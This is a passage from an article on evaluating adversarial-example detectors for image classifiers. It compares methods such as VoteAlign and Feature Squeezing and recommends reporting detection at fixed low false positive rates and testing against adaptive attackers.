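TTP measures how the model responds to padding around the image, and CSR measures how it responds to frequency filtering. Feature Squeezing is the closest of the four to a recovery-based detector. It reduces the image's range of colours and smooths it, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes. At this false positive rate, it missed nearly four-fifths of the attacks.

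If one in 1,000 inputs were an attack, about 79% of the inputs VoteAlign flags would be attacks, compared with 52% for TTP. VoteAlign also caught at least 99.48% of attacks by four other methods, including AutoAttack, although it was trained only on PGD. But every attack in these tests targeted only the classifier, not the detector, and used the same small perturbation budget as the training data.

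Wan and Yang also tested the detectors on other kinds of images, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With a threshold set on ImageNet, the GeoLID detector flagged 57% of clean satellite images. Setting the threshold on satellite images reduced this to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 84% to 29%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on 2,000 satellite images or 2,000 food photographs, and five on 2,000 texture images.

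VoteAlign combines a very low false positive rate with a high detection rate against uninformed attackers. It does this without estimating the perturbation or recovering the image, so its results don't show that recovery helps detection. A recovery model could still be useful after VoteAlign flags an image, and it would seldom run on clean images because VoteAlign raises so few false alarms.

### What an evaluation should report

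The most useful single result is the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, with the threshold set beforehand on separate clean images. The number of clean test images matters as much as the rate, because even if a detector raises no false alarms, it takes about 3,000 clean images to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. VoteAlign's 2,000 satellite images, for example, can at best show that the rate is below 0.15%.

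Researchers should report each attack separately and leave the training attack out of any average for new attacks. The averages for *FeatureLens* include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, which makes transfer look slightly better than it was. Researchers should also state whether their figures include attacks that failed to fool the classifier, since these are harmless and may be harder to detect.

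A test against an informed attacker should measure how often an image gets past the whole system, with a wrong label and no flag, when the attacker knows the classifier, the recovery model and the detector. If the system sends flagged images through recovery and back to the classifier, a flag alone doesn't count as a successful defence, because the final label may still be wrong. Gong and colleagues' adaptive test covers the recovery model but not the detector, so it can't be used to measure how often attacks get past the whole system.

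Tests on ordinary traffic should apply the same threshold to compressed, noisy and blurred images and to images from other sources, and the adversarial images should be degraded in the same ways. Small trials can be badly misleading. One of Kim and colleagues' detectors had an AUC of 1.000 in a trial with 100 images of each kind, but when they refitted it for the full set of 24,404 test images, it caught none of their own 1,002 adversarial images.

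Evaluations should also compare a recovery-based detector with simpler ones, including the label-change test and a detector that uses only the input image, on the same images and at the same false positive rate. Without these comparisons, a high detection rate may be due to easy attacks or a good classifier, and the perturbation estimate may have added nothing.
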